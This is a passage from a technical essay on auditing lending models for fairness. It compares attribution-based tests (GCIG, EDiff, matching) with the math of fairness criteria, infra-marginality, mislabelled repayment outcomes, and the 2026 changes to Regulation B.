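The quantity $s$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that the estimated risks account for, and it equals 1 only when prediction is perfect. The average risk among repayers is $\mu(1-s)$. Suppose an accurate common rule gave both groups the same distribution of attributions among repayers, and also among defaulters. The two groups would then have the same average risk within each outcome, and so the same $s$. But with the same $s$, their values of $\mu(1-s)$ can match only if their base rates are equal or $s=1$. If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, an accurate common rule must therefore give the groups different distributions of attributions among repayers, defaulters, or both, although the average attribution for a particular input could still match by coincidence.

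This is closely related to a theorem by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan. In an earlier paper with the same title as the 2023 one, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) explain that, except in trivial cases, no score can have three properties at once. The first is calibration, meaning that estimated risks match actual default rates in every group. The other two are equal average scores across groups among people with the positive outcome and among people with the negative outcome. Popoola and Sheppard cite the theorem when they review ways to measure the fairness of decisions, but they do not apply it to attributions, where the same problem arises.

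### Infra-marginality

Economists faced a similar problem when they tested human decisions for discrimination. Gary Becker proposed an "outcome test" that compares repayment among people who received loans. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender may be approving only exceptionally safe minority applicants. Equalized odds instead compares decisions among people with the same outcome.

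*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) uses police searches of cars to show how Becker's test can fail. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers. The test would suggest that officers search black drivers on weaker evidence, although they apply the same threshold to everyone.

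The problem is called infra-marginality because the test averages over people far from the margin, which here is the 10% cut-off. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) explains that the same problem arises in lending because a group's repayment rate is an average over people with different levels of risk.

Averages can even be misleading about which group is treated more harshly. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. In the first, officers search red drivers when the chance of contraband is at least 30% and blue drivers when it is at least 35%, so they treat red drivers more harshly. In the second, the cut-offs are 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so they treat blue drivers more harshly. Both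 situations produce the same search and success rates because the blue drivers' risks are more spread out in the second. Simoiu and colleagues therefore developed a statistical model that estimates cut-offs and risk distributions together, and applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina.

Error rates have the same weakness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of group risk distributions, the decision policy with the best expected results produces unequal false positive rates. "Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning roughly that exact equality would be a coincidence. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap, so a very large one could still be informative.

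Equal error rates can also result from worse predictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of rearrest for a violent offence in the COMPAS data and flagged everyone above 25%. Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate than white defendants. The researchers then made the predictions for black defendants less informative by giving high-risk and low-risk people their average risk. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, little better than guessing.

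### What philosophers make of these gaps

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives an example that also applies to attributions. The organisers of a caving trip need to exclude people over six feet tall, but they know only the length of each person's stride. They exclude everyone whose stride is above a certain length, and a man and a woman with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. In Long's illustrative numbers, this rule wrongly excludes 50% of the men and 20% of the women who are short enough for the trip. The organisers don't use sex, but men under six feet tend to have longer strides than women under six feet, so an auditor who compared attributions for stride among these people would find a gap.

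Long concludes that fairness depends on whether scores mean the same thing for each group and whether the cut-offs give proper weight to the harm that errors cause. On this view, unequal false positive rates do not in themselves indicate unfairness. In a second example, a teacher grades two sections of a course. The first section has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the second has the reverse. The teacher's B grades are right 80% of the time in both sections, yet 10% of the papers that deserve an A get a B in the first section and 40% do in the second.

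Only the B grades are equally reliable in both sections, though Long presents all the grading that way. By Long's numbers, an A is right 90% of the time in the first section and 60% in the second. Correcting this strengthens Long's point. If an A is right 90% of the time in both sections, about 49% of the papers that deserve an A in the second section get a B.

The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that such gaps can arise even when base rates are equal. In his example, each person has a coin labelled with its true probability of landing heads, and a predictor reads the label. *People are not coins* (2022), a reply to Hedden, describes the people as split between two rooms with the same average label. The labels are close to 0 or 1 in one room and closer to 0.5 in the other. The predictor seems perfectly fair, but it satisfies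 only one of eleven statistical criteria, calibration.

Suppose half the coins in one room have a 10% chance of heads and half have a 90% chance, while in a second room the chances are 40% and 60%. The average chance is 50% in both rooms. Among coins that land tails, however, the average chance of heads is 18% in the first room and 48% in the second. A lender could see the same pattern if one group's credit files were more informative than the other's, even if both groups defaulted equally often.

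*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recounts Fabian Beigang's related example of a criminal trial system that convicts innocent Muslims more often than innocent Christians in one county and less often in another. Judged by error rates, the system would be biased against both groups. An auditor could likewise find opposite gaps for the same credit model in two towns if the groups' finances differed in opposite ways.

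There is some disagreement about how much such simple cases can prove. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) warns that intuitions from oversimplified examples can mislead when applied to real algorithms. This is a good reason for caution in calling a particular predictor fair, but it does not affect the arithmetic, which applies to any population with imperfectly predictable outcomes. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* allows that violating these criteria may still be some initial evidence of bias. The strength of that evidence depends on how large a gap one would expect from a common rule in the same population.

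### Matching on features as well

Popoola and Sheppard can reply that CEC also matches people on their finances, which should bring their risks closer together. If two people match on every input, a rule applied to both gives them the same attributions, and the problem disappears.

Once people are matched on everything in their files, though, there is no need to match them on the outcome, because a common rule gives a repayer and a defaulter with identical files the same attributions. The definition of fair explanations in Popoola and Sheppard's survey also leaves out the outcome. It requires explanations to have the same distribution in each group among people with the same task-relevant features.

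In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) also uses matching, proposing to address the conflict between fairness criteria by calculating them on statistically matched groups. If the matching were perfect, a fair system would satisfy equalized odds and have equally reliable positive predictions in both groups.

Matching on only some of the factors that determine risk usually narrows the gap in risk between groups, but it can widen it. In the example with two groups, suppose that income and debt determine risk. Everyone in group 0 has a high income, everyone in group 1 has a low income, and half of each group has little debt. People with little debt have a risk of 5% in group 0 and 10% in group 1, and people with a lot of debt have a risk of 20% in group 0 and 40% in group 1. If an auditor matches repayers on debt but not on income, each low-debt repayer in group 0 is paired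 with someone in group 1 whose risk is 5 points higher, and each high-debt repayer with someone whose risk is 20 points higher. The average gap for group 0's repayers is then 11.9 points, compared with 10.1 points without matching.

The gap grows because 60% of group 1's repayers have little debt, compared with 54% of group 0's. This advantage made group 1 look safer in the comparison without matching. Matching on debt removes that advantage but leaves the difference in income.

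Researchers who study lenders' decisions face a similar problem. They often compare approval rates after adjusting for credit score, income and savings. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) points out that these researchers generally assume they have every relevant variable. An auditor who has the model at least knows its inputs, although few people may match closely on all of them.

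### Comparing people with the same estimated risk

Another option is to compare people with the same estimated risk instead of the same outcome. This fits Corbett-Davies and Goel's view that lenders and judges should generally treat similarly risky people similarly. It also removes luck from the comparison, because a safe borrower who happens to default is still compared with other safe borrowers.

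The auditor then needs a risk estimate other than the model's own score. People with the same score and baseline have the same total attribution, whether or not the scoring rule depends on group. If a lender subtracted 0.5 from the score of everyone in group 1, people with equal scores would still have equal totals, so comparing those totals would not reveal the penalty.

A separate estimate of risk can be biased even when the labels are correct. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates risk from an applicant's zip code alone, ignoring income and credit history. The estimates are calibrated if black and white applicants in the same area default equally often. But the estimates make a careful borrower in a high-default area look risky, and if most black applicants live in such areas, the bank can use the estimates to refuse nearly all of them. An auditor who relied on the same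 estimates would not detect the bias.

Leaving out group membership can also distort the estimates. In the diabetes data, Asian patients have a higher risk than White patients of the same age and body mass index. A model without race therefore underestimates risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for White patients. Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculate that when this model estimates a risk of 1.5%, the actual risk is about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. Matching Asian and White patients at this estimate would pair people whose actual risks differ by a factor of about three.

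Adding group to the risk estimate corrects this error but changes which lender passes the test. If people with the same file have different risks depending on their group, people from different groups with the same risk must have different files. A lender that applies the same rule to both groups will give them different scores, so the comparison will show a gap. There will be no gap in total attributions for a lender whose rule depends on group in exactly the way risk does, because it will give them the same score.

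## Telling different rules from different inputs

A lender can score everyone with the same accurate formula and still have an attribution gap between groups among people with the same repayment outcome. An auditor who finds such a gap needs to know how much of it comes from the formula and how much from differences in the groups' finances.

### What a gap consists of

Take people with one outcome, such as repayers, and let $\delta_j$ be group 1's average for input $j$ minus group 0's. A linear common rule gives input $j$ the same weight $w_j$ in both groups. The difference between the groups' average scores is then

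$$\bar f_1-\bar f_0=\sum_j w_j\,\delta_j$$

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, derive a version that covers both outcomes at once, using bail decisions as their example. They fit one regression that predicts the score from group $A$ and true outcome $Y$, and a similar one for each input:

$$f=\alpha+\Delta A+\phi Y+\varepsilon,\qquad x_j=\mu_j+\Gamma_jA+\psi_jY+\nu_j$$

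Here $\Delta$ is the score gap at equal outcomes and $\Gamma_j$ is the gap in input $j$ at equal outcomes. The score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so multiplying each input's equation by its weight and adding them up gives an equation for the score. The combined error is still uncorrelated with group and outcome, which makes this the same regression as the first one. The coefficients on group must therefore match:

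$$\Delta=\sum_j w_j\,\Gamma_j$$

With a yes-or-no outcome, each $\Gamma_j$ is a weighted average of the gaps among people with each outcome. Arnold and colleagues give the example of prior convictions. If biased policing has led to more convictions for Black defendants than for white defendants who pose the same risk of misconduct, any formula that counts convictions will give the Black defendants higher risk scores, even if it never uses race.

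Each product $w_j\delta_j$ is also the gap between the two groups' average attributions for input $j$. With a shared baseline $x'$, a person's attribution for input $j$ is $w_j(x_j-x'_j)$, and the baseline cancels when the auditor subtracts one group's average from the other's. Using the same rule for both groups therefore still produces an attribution gap for every input that the rule uses and whose average differs between the groups.

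If the weights also differ, the gap has two parts. Write $m_j^0$ and $m_j^1$ for the groups' average inputs within the outcome:

$$w_j^1(m_j^1-x'_j)-w_j^0(m_j^0-x'_j)=w_j^0(m_j^1-m_j^0)+(w_j^1-w_j^0)(m_j^1-x'_j)$$

The first term on the right comes from different inputs and the second from different rules. Labour economists use a similar split, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study wage gaps.

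Average attributions alone do not show how much of a gap between groups comes from different rules and how much from different inputs. Suppose the baseline income is \$40,000. One lender gives income a weight of 0.04 per \$1,000 for everyone, and repayers earn an average of \$60,000 in group 0 and \$50,000 in group 1, so their average attributions for income are 0.8 and 0.4. At a second lender, repayers in both groups earn an average of \$60,000, but the weight is 0.04 for group 0 and 0.02 for group 1. The average attributions are again 0.8 and 0.4.

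### GCIG in a linear model

GCIG uses the same products. It explains one person against each group's average for that person's label, and in a linear model the two explanations differ by

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x;b_{y,0})-\mathrm{IG}_j(x;b_{y,1})=w_j(b_{y,1,j}-b_{y,0,j})=w_j\,\delta_j$$

The person's own inputs cancel, so the difference is the same for everyone with that label. Popoola and Sheppard write in their survey that GCIG reduces in the linear case to the sum of the squared products, $\sum_j (w_j\delta_j)^2$. The square root of this sum is the length, or norm, of the list of products. Squaring removes the signs, so products that cancel in the score gap still increase the norm.

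The table shows two possible populations of repayers. The lender uses the formula from the first section, with a weight of 0.04 on income in thousands of dollars and −0.05 on debt as a percentage of income. Each gap is group 1's average minus group 0's.

| Group 1's repayers | Income gap | Debt gap | Income product | Debt product | Score gap | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer, with more debt | −10 | +4 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.45 |
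| Poorer, with less debt | −10 | −8 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.57 |

In the second population, the groups have the same average score, but the norm is larger than in the first. Arnold and colleagues think such cancellation is unlikely to arise by chance in a conventional algorithm, but a lender can produce it deliberately. One of their methods chooses weights that make $\sum_j w_j\Gamma_j$ equal zero, and the norm would still be positive for such a model. But the lender in the table uses the same rule for both groups in both populations, so a positive norm is not evidence of a group-dependent rule.

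The linear formula is exact only before normalising, and Popoola and Sheppard normalise the attributions when they define GCIG. Suppose that in the second population, repayers in group 0 earn \$60,000 on average and spend 34% of it on debt, while those in group 1 earn \$50,000 and spend 26%. A repayer who earns \$55,000 and spends 30% on debt has attributions of (−0.2, +0.2) against group 0's average and (+0.2, −0.2) against group 1's. These point in opposite directions, so the normalised score is 1, the maximum. A repayer who earns \$70,000 and spends 40% on debt scores only 0.04, although the difference before normalising is 0.57 for both repayers.

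GCIG can also miss a group-dependent rule. If a lender has a separate formula for each group, both explanations of a person in group 1 use only group 1's weights. When the groups have the same average inputs within each outcome, GCIG is zero no matter how much the formulas differ. A single model that takes group as an input is easier to check with GCIG because the group input differs between the two baselines.

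When the linear version is used as a training penalty, training can reduce it only by putting less weight on inputs whose averages differ between groups. That might be desirable for zip code, but for income it could discard useful information about repayment.

### Changing only the protected attribute

For EDiff, Germino, Zhao and colleagues, in *Explanation Difference*, change only the protected attribute in a copy of each file and compare the attributions. If a lender has a separate linear formula for each group, an auditor can run the same file through both. With a shared baseline, the attribution for input $j$ changes by

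$$(w_j^1-w_j^0)(x_j-x'_j)$$

Only the weights differ, so a common rule gives exactly zero.

Germino and colleagues tested EDiff on nine datasets. They computed attributions with FastSHAP, a neural network trained to approximate SHAP values quickly, and ranked nine training methods from best to worst. Two methods designed to equalise decisions between groups had the worst average ranks for EDiff, at 7.0 and 7.5, against 6.1 for ordinary training. This result makes sense if the groups' inputs differ, because a model can equalise its decisions by treating group membership as a reason for or against approval.

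This happened in one trial with law students, where the model predicted who would pass the bar exam. Adversarial debiasing brought the predicted pass rates for men and women within 0.0003 of each other. The resulting model had an EDiff of 0.43, and Germino and colleagues found that it counted being male against a student. Their own method, which also penalises EDiff during training, had an EDiff of 0.03 and a gap in predicted pass rates of 0.0027. But a useless model can easily have a low EDiff. Training on EDiff alone gave the best average rank for EDiff and the worst for AUC.

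EDiff does not detect proxies, which seriously limits its use in lending. US lenders generally keep protected attributes out of their scoring models, so most of those models would have an EDiff of zero whatever other inputs they used.

Popoola and Sheppard also object that changing race but keeping the zip code can create a person "who may not exist statistically". The Adult census data, which Germino and colleagues use, has a column that distinguishes husbands from wives, so changing only a husband's sex produces a female husband. This does not matter for a linear formula, which applies the same weights to every file. But a neural network's training data contains few or no such files, so its scores for them may be a poor guide to its scores for real people.

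EDiff does not use the repayment outcome, and adding it would help little because the outcome would not change the comparison between a file and its copy. An auditor could still report results separately for repayers and defaulters.

The swap is more informative alongside an ordinary comparison between groups. Van den Bulck and colleagues do both in a study of language models that turn SHAP values into written explanations for people who received an adverse decision. They generate each explanation with the protected attribute disclosed, withheld and swapped. If groups differ when the attribute is withheld, the difference must come from the other inputs, while a change after swapping comes from the attribute. Differences in accuracy came from the other inputs, because the language models made plausible but false statements about certain values and those values were more common in some groups.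 Differences in tone and in how much the text explained came from the attribute. The study covers the written explanations and not the credit model, but the same design could separate rules from inputs in a model that uses a protected attribute.

### Matching people with similar files

GPF-FAE, described earlier, matches similar people across groups and applies a permutation test to their attributions. In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) pick 50 people at random from each group and find each one's nearest neighbour in the other group, which gives 100 pairs. A model passes if the p-value is above 0.05. The p-value is the share of random shuffles of the group labels that produce a distance between the groups' attributions at least as large as the observed one.

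To check the test, Wang and colleagues built a fair and an unfair model for each of nine datasets. The unfair models used the protected attribute, which raised scores for one group and lowered them for the other. The p-values for these models were close to zero. The fair models used only inputs with a low correlation with the protected attribute. Eight of them had p-values of at least 0.94, and the one for German Credit had a p-value of 0.525.

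For most of these datasets, the fair models applied the same rule to both groups, whose inputs were fairly similar, so they do not show whether the test can tell different rules from different inputs. The COMPAS model is more informative. It predicted rearrest at rates that differed by 18 percentage points between racial groups, yet the test gave a p-value of 1.000. Matching seems to have removed the effect of different inputs here.

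If every pair matches exactly and the same rule applies to both groups, their sets of attributions are identical, so every shuffle produces a distance at least as large and the p-value is 1.000. Two independent samples from the same distribution would have an average p-value of about 0.5. Values near 1 therefore reflect close matching and suggest that the test could miss a small difference in rules. If matching had no effect, a fair model would get about the 0.525 found for German Credit, which Wang and colleagues regard as relatively low. The German Credit test set contains only 200 people, so good matches are probably scarce.

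The p-value also depends on the number of pairs. A small difference between rules might pass the test with 100 pairs and fail it with 10,000, so the p-value does not measure how unfair a model is.

Close matching also hides proxies. If two people live in the same zip code, the model's weight on zip code cannot create a difference between them. A very strong proxy can still show up because it prevents close matches. For example, Wang and colleagues' simulated data include an input that is usually near 1 for one group and near 0 for the other. Nearest neighbours from different groups will usually differ on this input, and if the model uses it, their attributions will usually differ too.

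GPF-FAE ignores the repayment outcome, which loses nothing when the matches are exact. When they are rougher, the outcome gives some information about the inputs that still differ, and using it can make the comparison better or worse. It makes the comparison worse in the earlier example with two levels of debt, where the full groups had equal shares of people with little debt but their repayers did not.

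Some researchers hold just one input fixed. In *Shapley values and fairness*, Giudici and Neelakantan split 157,269 mortgage applications in New York by loan amount and trained a new model on each half. In a random forest trained on all loan sizes, race was the least important of seven inputs, with 3% of total importance. In the model trained on larger loans, it was the most important, with 91%. The results show that models of large and small loans can rely on race to different degrees. Because each half had its own model, they don't show how any single model treats similar applicants of different races.

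### Relevant features and proxies

The standard for fair explanations in Popoola and Sheppard's survey does cover proxies. It excludes the protected attribute and its proxies from the task-relevant features, $X_{\text{rel}}$, and requires explanations $E(X)$ to have the same distribution in both groups once those features match:

$$P(E(X)\in S\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,A=0)=P(E(X)\in S\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,A=1)$$

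The standard must hold for every value $x$ and every set of explanations $S$. Suppose income and debt are relevant but zip code is not. If a model uses zip code, two applicants with the same income and debt can receive different attributions. If the distribution of zip codes among applicants with the same income and debt differs between groups, the model violates the standard, even if it applies the same weights to everyone.

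The survey describes EDiff as the most direct way to measure this standard, but EDiff is zero for the zip-code lender, which fails the standard. The survey also says GCIG's linear formula shows what the standard requires of a model's weights. This is incorrect for a lender that applies one rule to everyone and uses only income and debt. With a shared baseline, two people with the same income and debt always get the same attributions, so the lender meets the standard with any weights. GCIG's linear formula is still positive if the groups' average incomes differ within an outcome.

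Deciding which features are relevant is the difficult step, and Popoola and Sheppard's papers are inconsistent about it. The CEC paper lists length of credit history as a typical financial feature, while the survey lists credit history among the proxies that may carry information about a protected attribute. The survey also gives occupation as an example of a proxy for gender, but the CEC experiment on Adult uses occupation to match men with women. Many inputs both predict repayment and differ between groups, and no statistical test can determine whether a lender should be allowed to use them.

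As with exact matching, the repayment outcome adds nothing here if the model uses only relevant features. If the model also uses proxies, adding the outcome changes which people the auditor compares and can widen or narrow the gap.

The next table applies the tests to three lenders. The first uses income and debt with the same weights for everyone, but the groups' average incomes differ among people with the same repayment outcome. The second also uses zip code, which differs between the groups even among people with the same income and debt. The third uses a separate formula for each group, and the groups' inputs have the same distribution within each outcome. The shared baseline differs from the average inputs. For EDiff, the auditor runs each file through both of the third lender's formulas.

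| Comparison | Different incomes | Zip code | Separate formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attributions within an outcome | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| GCIG | Gap | Gap | No gap |
| EDiff | No gap | No gap | Gap |
| Exact matching on all inputs | No gap | No gap | Gap |
| Exact matching on income and debt | No gap | Gap | Gap |

Comparing average attributions within an outcome does not distinguish any of these lenders from the others. EDiff and exact matching on all inputs identify the lender with different rules. Matching on income and debt alone also detects the use of zip code, provided the auditor has good reason to treat zip code as irrelevant.

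### Can an audit certify a model?

Popoola and Sheppard's survey argues that no method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can certify that its reasoning is fair. The argument has three steps:

1. Start with an unfair model and a fair one.
2. Build a third model that copies the unfair model on real applications and the fair model on the files that the auditor submits.
3. The auditor sees the same outputs as from the fair model, and so calculates the same explanations, while real applicants face the unfair one.

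This requires the third model to distinguish the auditor's files from real applications. Some explanation methods make that easy because they create artificial files. SHAP, for example, often combines one person's income with another's debt. A dishonest lender could train a model to recognise files with unlikely combinations and treat those files fairly. EDiff's copies have the same weakness when they combine inputs that rarely occur together.

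The survey's further claim that the limit would remain "even with infinite data" is too strong if the auditor can test every possible file on the same model that the lender uses for real applicants. Two models with the same output for every file also have the same attributions, so by the survey's definition they are either both fair or both unfair in the same population. The proof is about auditors who see only some of a model's behaviour, which is usual in practice.

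A second argument in the survey is that nobody can observe the same person as a member of both groups. This makes it hard to find out how group membership affects income or education. But an auditor can find out how a formula treats a particular file by changing the file and running the formula again.

An audit can find violations, but passing an audit does not prove there are none. The survey calls the result a lower bound on fairness, but an audit that may miss violations gives a lower bound on *unfairness*. Auditors can get stronger evidence by resubmitting real applications, checking that the scores match the lender's records, and inspecting the formula. For a simple scorecard, they can read the weights directly.

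### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The distinction between different rules and different inputs resembles the one in US lending law between disparate treatment and disparate impact. A lender that gives income a different weight for women than for men treats applicants differently because of sex, which resembles disparate treatment. A lender that uses the same formula for everyone may have a disparate impact if the inputs put one group at a disadvantage. The match is not exact, because a lender that deliberately uses zip code as a substitute for race may be engaging in disparate treatment even though its formula has the same weights for everyone.

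Popoola and Sheppard make a stronger legal claim in the CEC paper. They write that when a model approves two financially similar applicants for different reasons, this hidden bias "constitutes disparate treatment under ECOA", the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Their example is a lender that judges men mainly on credit score and women mainly on employment history.

The example is plausible because the Act covers discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction, so equal approval rates would not necessarily excuse a lender that deliberately used different criteria for men and women. But a high CEC score does not show that a lender did this, because the same rule applied to both groups can also produce a high score. The large share of people in regime B in the HMDA experiment therefore does not mean that half of them received disparate treatment. Evidence that changing only an applicant's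 sex changes the model's credit score would support a claim of disparate treatment much better.

A gap at equal outcomes is closer to disparate impact. Arnold and colleagues say that conventional algorithms may face liability on that basis if they give different average risk scores to people with the same true outcome. Their proposed remedy carries the opposite risk. It subtracts each input's group gap, $\Gamma_jA$, before fitting new weights $\tilde w_j$. In terms of the original inputs, the new score is

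$$f=\tilde b+\sum_j\tilde w_jx_j-A\sum_j\tilde w_j\Gamma_j$$

The weights are the same for everyone, but the last term adds or subtracts a fixed amount for group 1. If the gaps in the first population of the earlier table were the same among defaulters, and the lender kept its original weights, everyone in group 1 would receive an extra 0.6 points. The groups would then have equal average scores among people with the same outcome, but two people with identical files could get different decisions because of their group. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that this explicit use of race may count as disparate treatment and describe their method's legal status as unclear.

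### Regulation B in late 2026

Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact is now in dispute. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which changed the disparate-impact provisions of Regulation B, the regulation that implements the Act. The rule took effect on July 21. It expressly states that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

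Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the agency had never taken this position before. The agency received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

The rule faces at least two lawsuits. One, in the federal court for the District of Columbia, seeks to vacate it, according to the NCLC, a consumer advocacy organisation. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed another in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the agency's interpretation (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

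Lenders can still be liable for disparate impact on some loans despite the change to Regulation B. An analysis on Mondaq advises them to keep testing for it because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still recognise it. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages but not ordinary credit cards or car loans. For those, a lender that applies the same rule to everyone but disadvantages one group may face a claim under state law, though not under Regulation B as it now stands. A lender that deliberately uses a different rule for each group still risks a federal claim.

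## Repayment labels that are wrong or recorded too early

An auditor who compares repayers across groups relies on the lender's records to identify who repaid. If those records are wrong more often for one group, the audit can find an attribution gap even when the lender applies the same rule to everyone, or find no gap when the lender uses different rules for different groups.

### How labels go wrong

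The simplest cause of a wrong label is a record-keeping mistake. If a lender credits a payment to the wrong account, or a credit bureau merges the files of two people with similar names, someone who paid on time can appear as a defaulter.

Lenders also treat struggling borrowers differently. One borrower who loses a job may get a three-month payment break and never be recorded as late, while another in the same position gets no break and is soon 90 days late. A lender that phones late payers after a week will probably record fewer defaults than one that waits two months. If one group gets more payment breaks or earlier calls, fewer of its members will be labeled as defaulters.

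Some indirect evidence suggests that reporting differs between groups. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that credit scores predict default less accurately for minority US mortgage applicants than for other applicants. Differences in credit files, such as shorter histories, explained about half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no past default on file. Blattner and Nelson think the reasons include differences in how defaults get reported and real differences in how predictable default is.

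Repayment labels also depend on how the lender defines default, usually as a number of days past due, from 30 to 180. *A procedure for loss-optimising default definitions across simulated credit risk scenarios* (2019) describes this choice as largely a matter of managers' judgement, and warns that a strict threshold labels borrowers as defaulters when they would have started paying again. *Simulation-based optimisation of the timing of loan recovery across different portfolios* (2020) points out that a loan can also "cure" after crossing the threshold, when the borrower pays off the arrears.

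Some definitions class certain accounts as neither good nor bad. In *Banking retail consumer finance data generator* (2011), an account is good if it was never more than one instalment behind during the following year, bad if it was more than three behind, and otherwise indeterminate. Dropping the indeterminate accounts makes the labels cleaner, but it removes borrowers who fell behind and recovered, who may be more common in one group than another.

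### What wrong labels do to an average

A recorded stratum is a mixture of people who belong in it and people who do not. For group $g$, let $m_{R,g}$ and $m_{D,g}$ be the average attributions of true repayers and true defaulters, and let $c_{D,g}$ be the share of recorded defaulters who really repaid. The average among recorded defaulters is then

$$\tilde m_{D,g}=(1-c_{D,g})\,m_{D,g}+c_{D,g}\,m_{R,g}$$

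The formula for recorded repayers is the same with $R$ and $D$ swapped. Both formulas assume that people with wrong labels are typical of others in their group with the same true outcome.

The share $c_{D,g}$ depends on the group's default rate $d_g$ as well as on how often the records are wrong. If the lender records a share $\rho_g$ of repayers as defaulters and a share $\eta_g$ of defaulters as repayers, then

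$$c_{D,g}=\frac{(1-d_g)\,\rho_g}{(1-d_g)\,\rho_g+d_g\,(1-\eta_g)}$$

Suppose that each group has 1,000 people, 20% of whom default, and that a common rule gives every repayer an attribution of +0.5 and every defaulter −0.5. The records for group 0 are correct, but the lender records 10% of group 1's repayers as defaulters. Group 1 then has 280 recorded defaulters, of whom 200 defaulted and 80 repaid. Their average attribution is

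$$\frac{200\times(-0.5)+80\times0.5}{280}\approx-0.21$$

The average in group 0 is −0.5. The gap of 0.29 comes entirely from errors in the recorded labels. Recorded repayers still average +0.5 in both groups because none of them are mislabeled.

The next table compares this case with three in which the lender makes the same mistake equally often in both groups. In the last row, the lender weighs debt more heavily for group 1, whose true attributions are +0.8 and −0.8.

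| Rule | Default rates (groups 0, 1) | Repayers recorded as defaulters (groups 0, 1) | Recorded defaulters, group 0 | Recorded defaulters, group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20%, 20% | 0%, 10% | −0.50 | −0.21 | 0.29 |
| Common | 20%, 20% | 10%, 10% | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Common | 10%, 30% | 10%, 10% | −0.03 | −0.31 | 0.28 |
| Group-dependent | 20%, 20% | 10%, 10% | −0.21 | −0.34 | 0.13 |

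Equal error rates are harmless for a common rule only if the groups also default equally often. When 10% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 default, equal error rates create almost as large a gap as one-sided errors did. Group 0 has 90 repayers wrongly recorded as defaulters and only 100 real defaulters, while group 1 has 70 and 300. This case is likely to arise often, because differences in default rates are the reason for comparing people within outcomes. In the last row, the errors shrink a real gap from 0.30 to 0.13.

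Label errors can also hide a real gap completely. In the earlier debt example, repayers have a debt ratio of 30 and defaulters have a ratio of 50. With a baseline of 30, repayers have attributions of zero under any weight. If the weight is −0.05 for group 0 and −0.08 for group 1, defaulters have attributions of −1.0 and −1.6. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, 20% of each group defaults, and the lender records 15% of group 1's repayers as defaulters. Group 1's recorded defaulters are then 200 people at −1.6 and 120 people at 0. They average −1.0, the same as in group 0, so neither stratum shows a gap in average attributions. An auditor could still detect the difference from the individual attributions, because every recorded defaulter in group 0 is at −1.0, while those in group 1 are at either −1.6 or 0.

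Wrong labels distort the comparison less if the mislabeled people were borderline cases. In the first row of the table, suppose the 80 wrongly recorded repayers had an average attribution of −0.3 instead of +0.5. Group 1's recorded defaulters would average −0.44, leaving a gap of only 0.06. Compared with someone whose file the bureau mixed up with another person's, a borrower who reached 90 days past due and then caught up probably looks more like a defaulter. Disputes over the definition of default may therefore distort average attributions less than clerical errors do.

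When defaults are rare, a few errors can put many repayers in the default stratum relative to its size. If 2% of borrowers default and the lender wrongly records 1% of repayers as defaulters, about a third of the recorded defaulters are repayers. Errors affect the repaid stratum much less. Even if the lender missed half of all defaults, only about 1% of recorded repayers would be defaulters.

### Two records of the same borrowers

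Blattner and Nelson provide real data on how much two default records can disagree. For approved US mortgages, they compare default on the mortgage with falling at least 90 days behind on some other loan. They needed the second measure to study rejected mortgage applicants. The percentages below are calculated from their counts of 15.4 million non-minority and 2.3 million minority borrowers.

| | Non-minority | Minority |
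|---|---|---|
| Defaulted on the mortgage | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| Mortgage repayers who defaulted on another loan | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Share of people in default on another loan who had repaid the mortgage | 59% | 56% |
| Share of people not in default on another loan who had defaulted on the mortgage | 3.5% | 7.0% |

Here "repaid" means only that the borrower had not defaulted on the mortgage by the time of measurement.

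If an auditor of a mortgage model used repayment of other loans as the label, the error rate among mortgage repayers would be twice as high for minority borrowers. But the share of wrong labels among recorded defaulters would be almost the same across groups, because minority borrowers also defaulted on their mortgages twice as often. With attributions of +0.5 and −0.5 for everyone, the gap between groups would be about 0.03 among recorded defaulters and 0.04 among recorded repayers.

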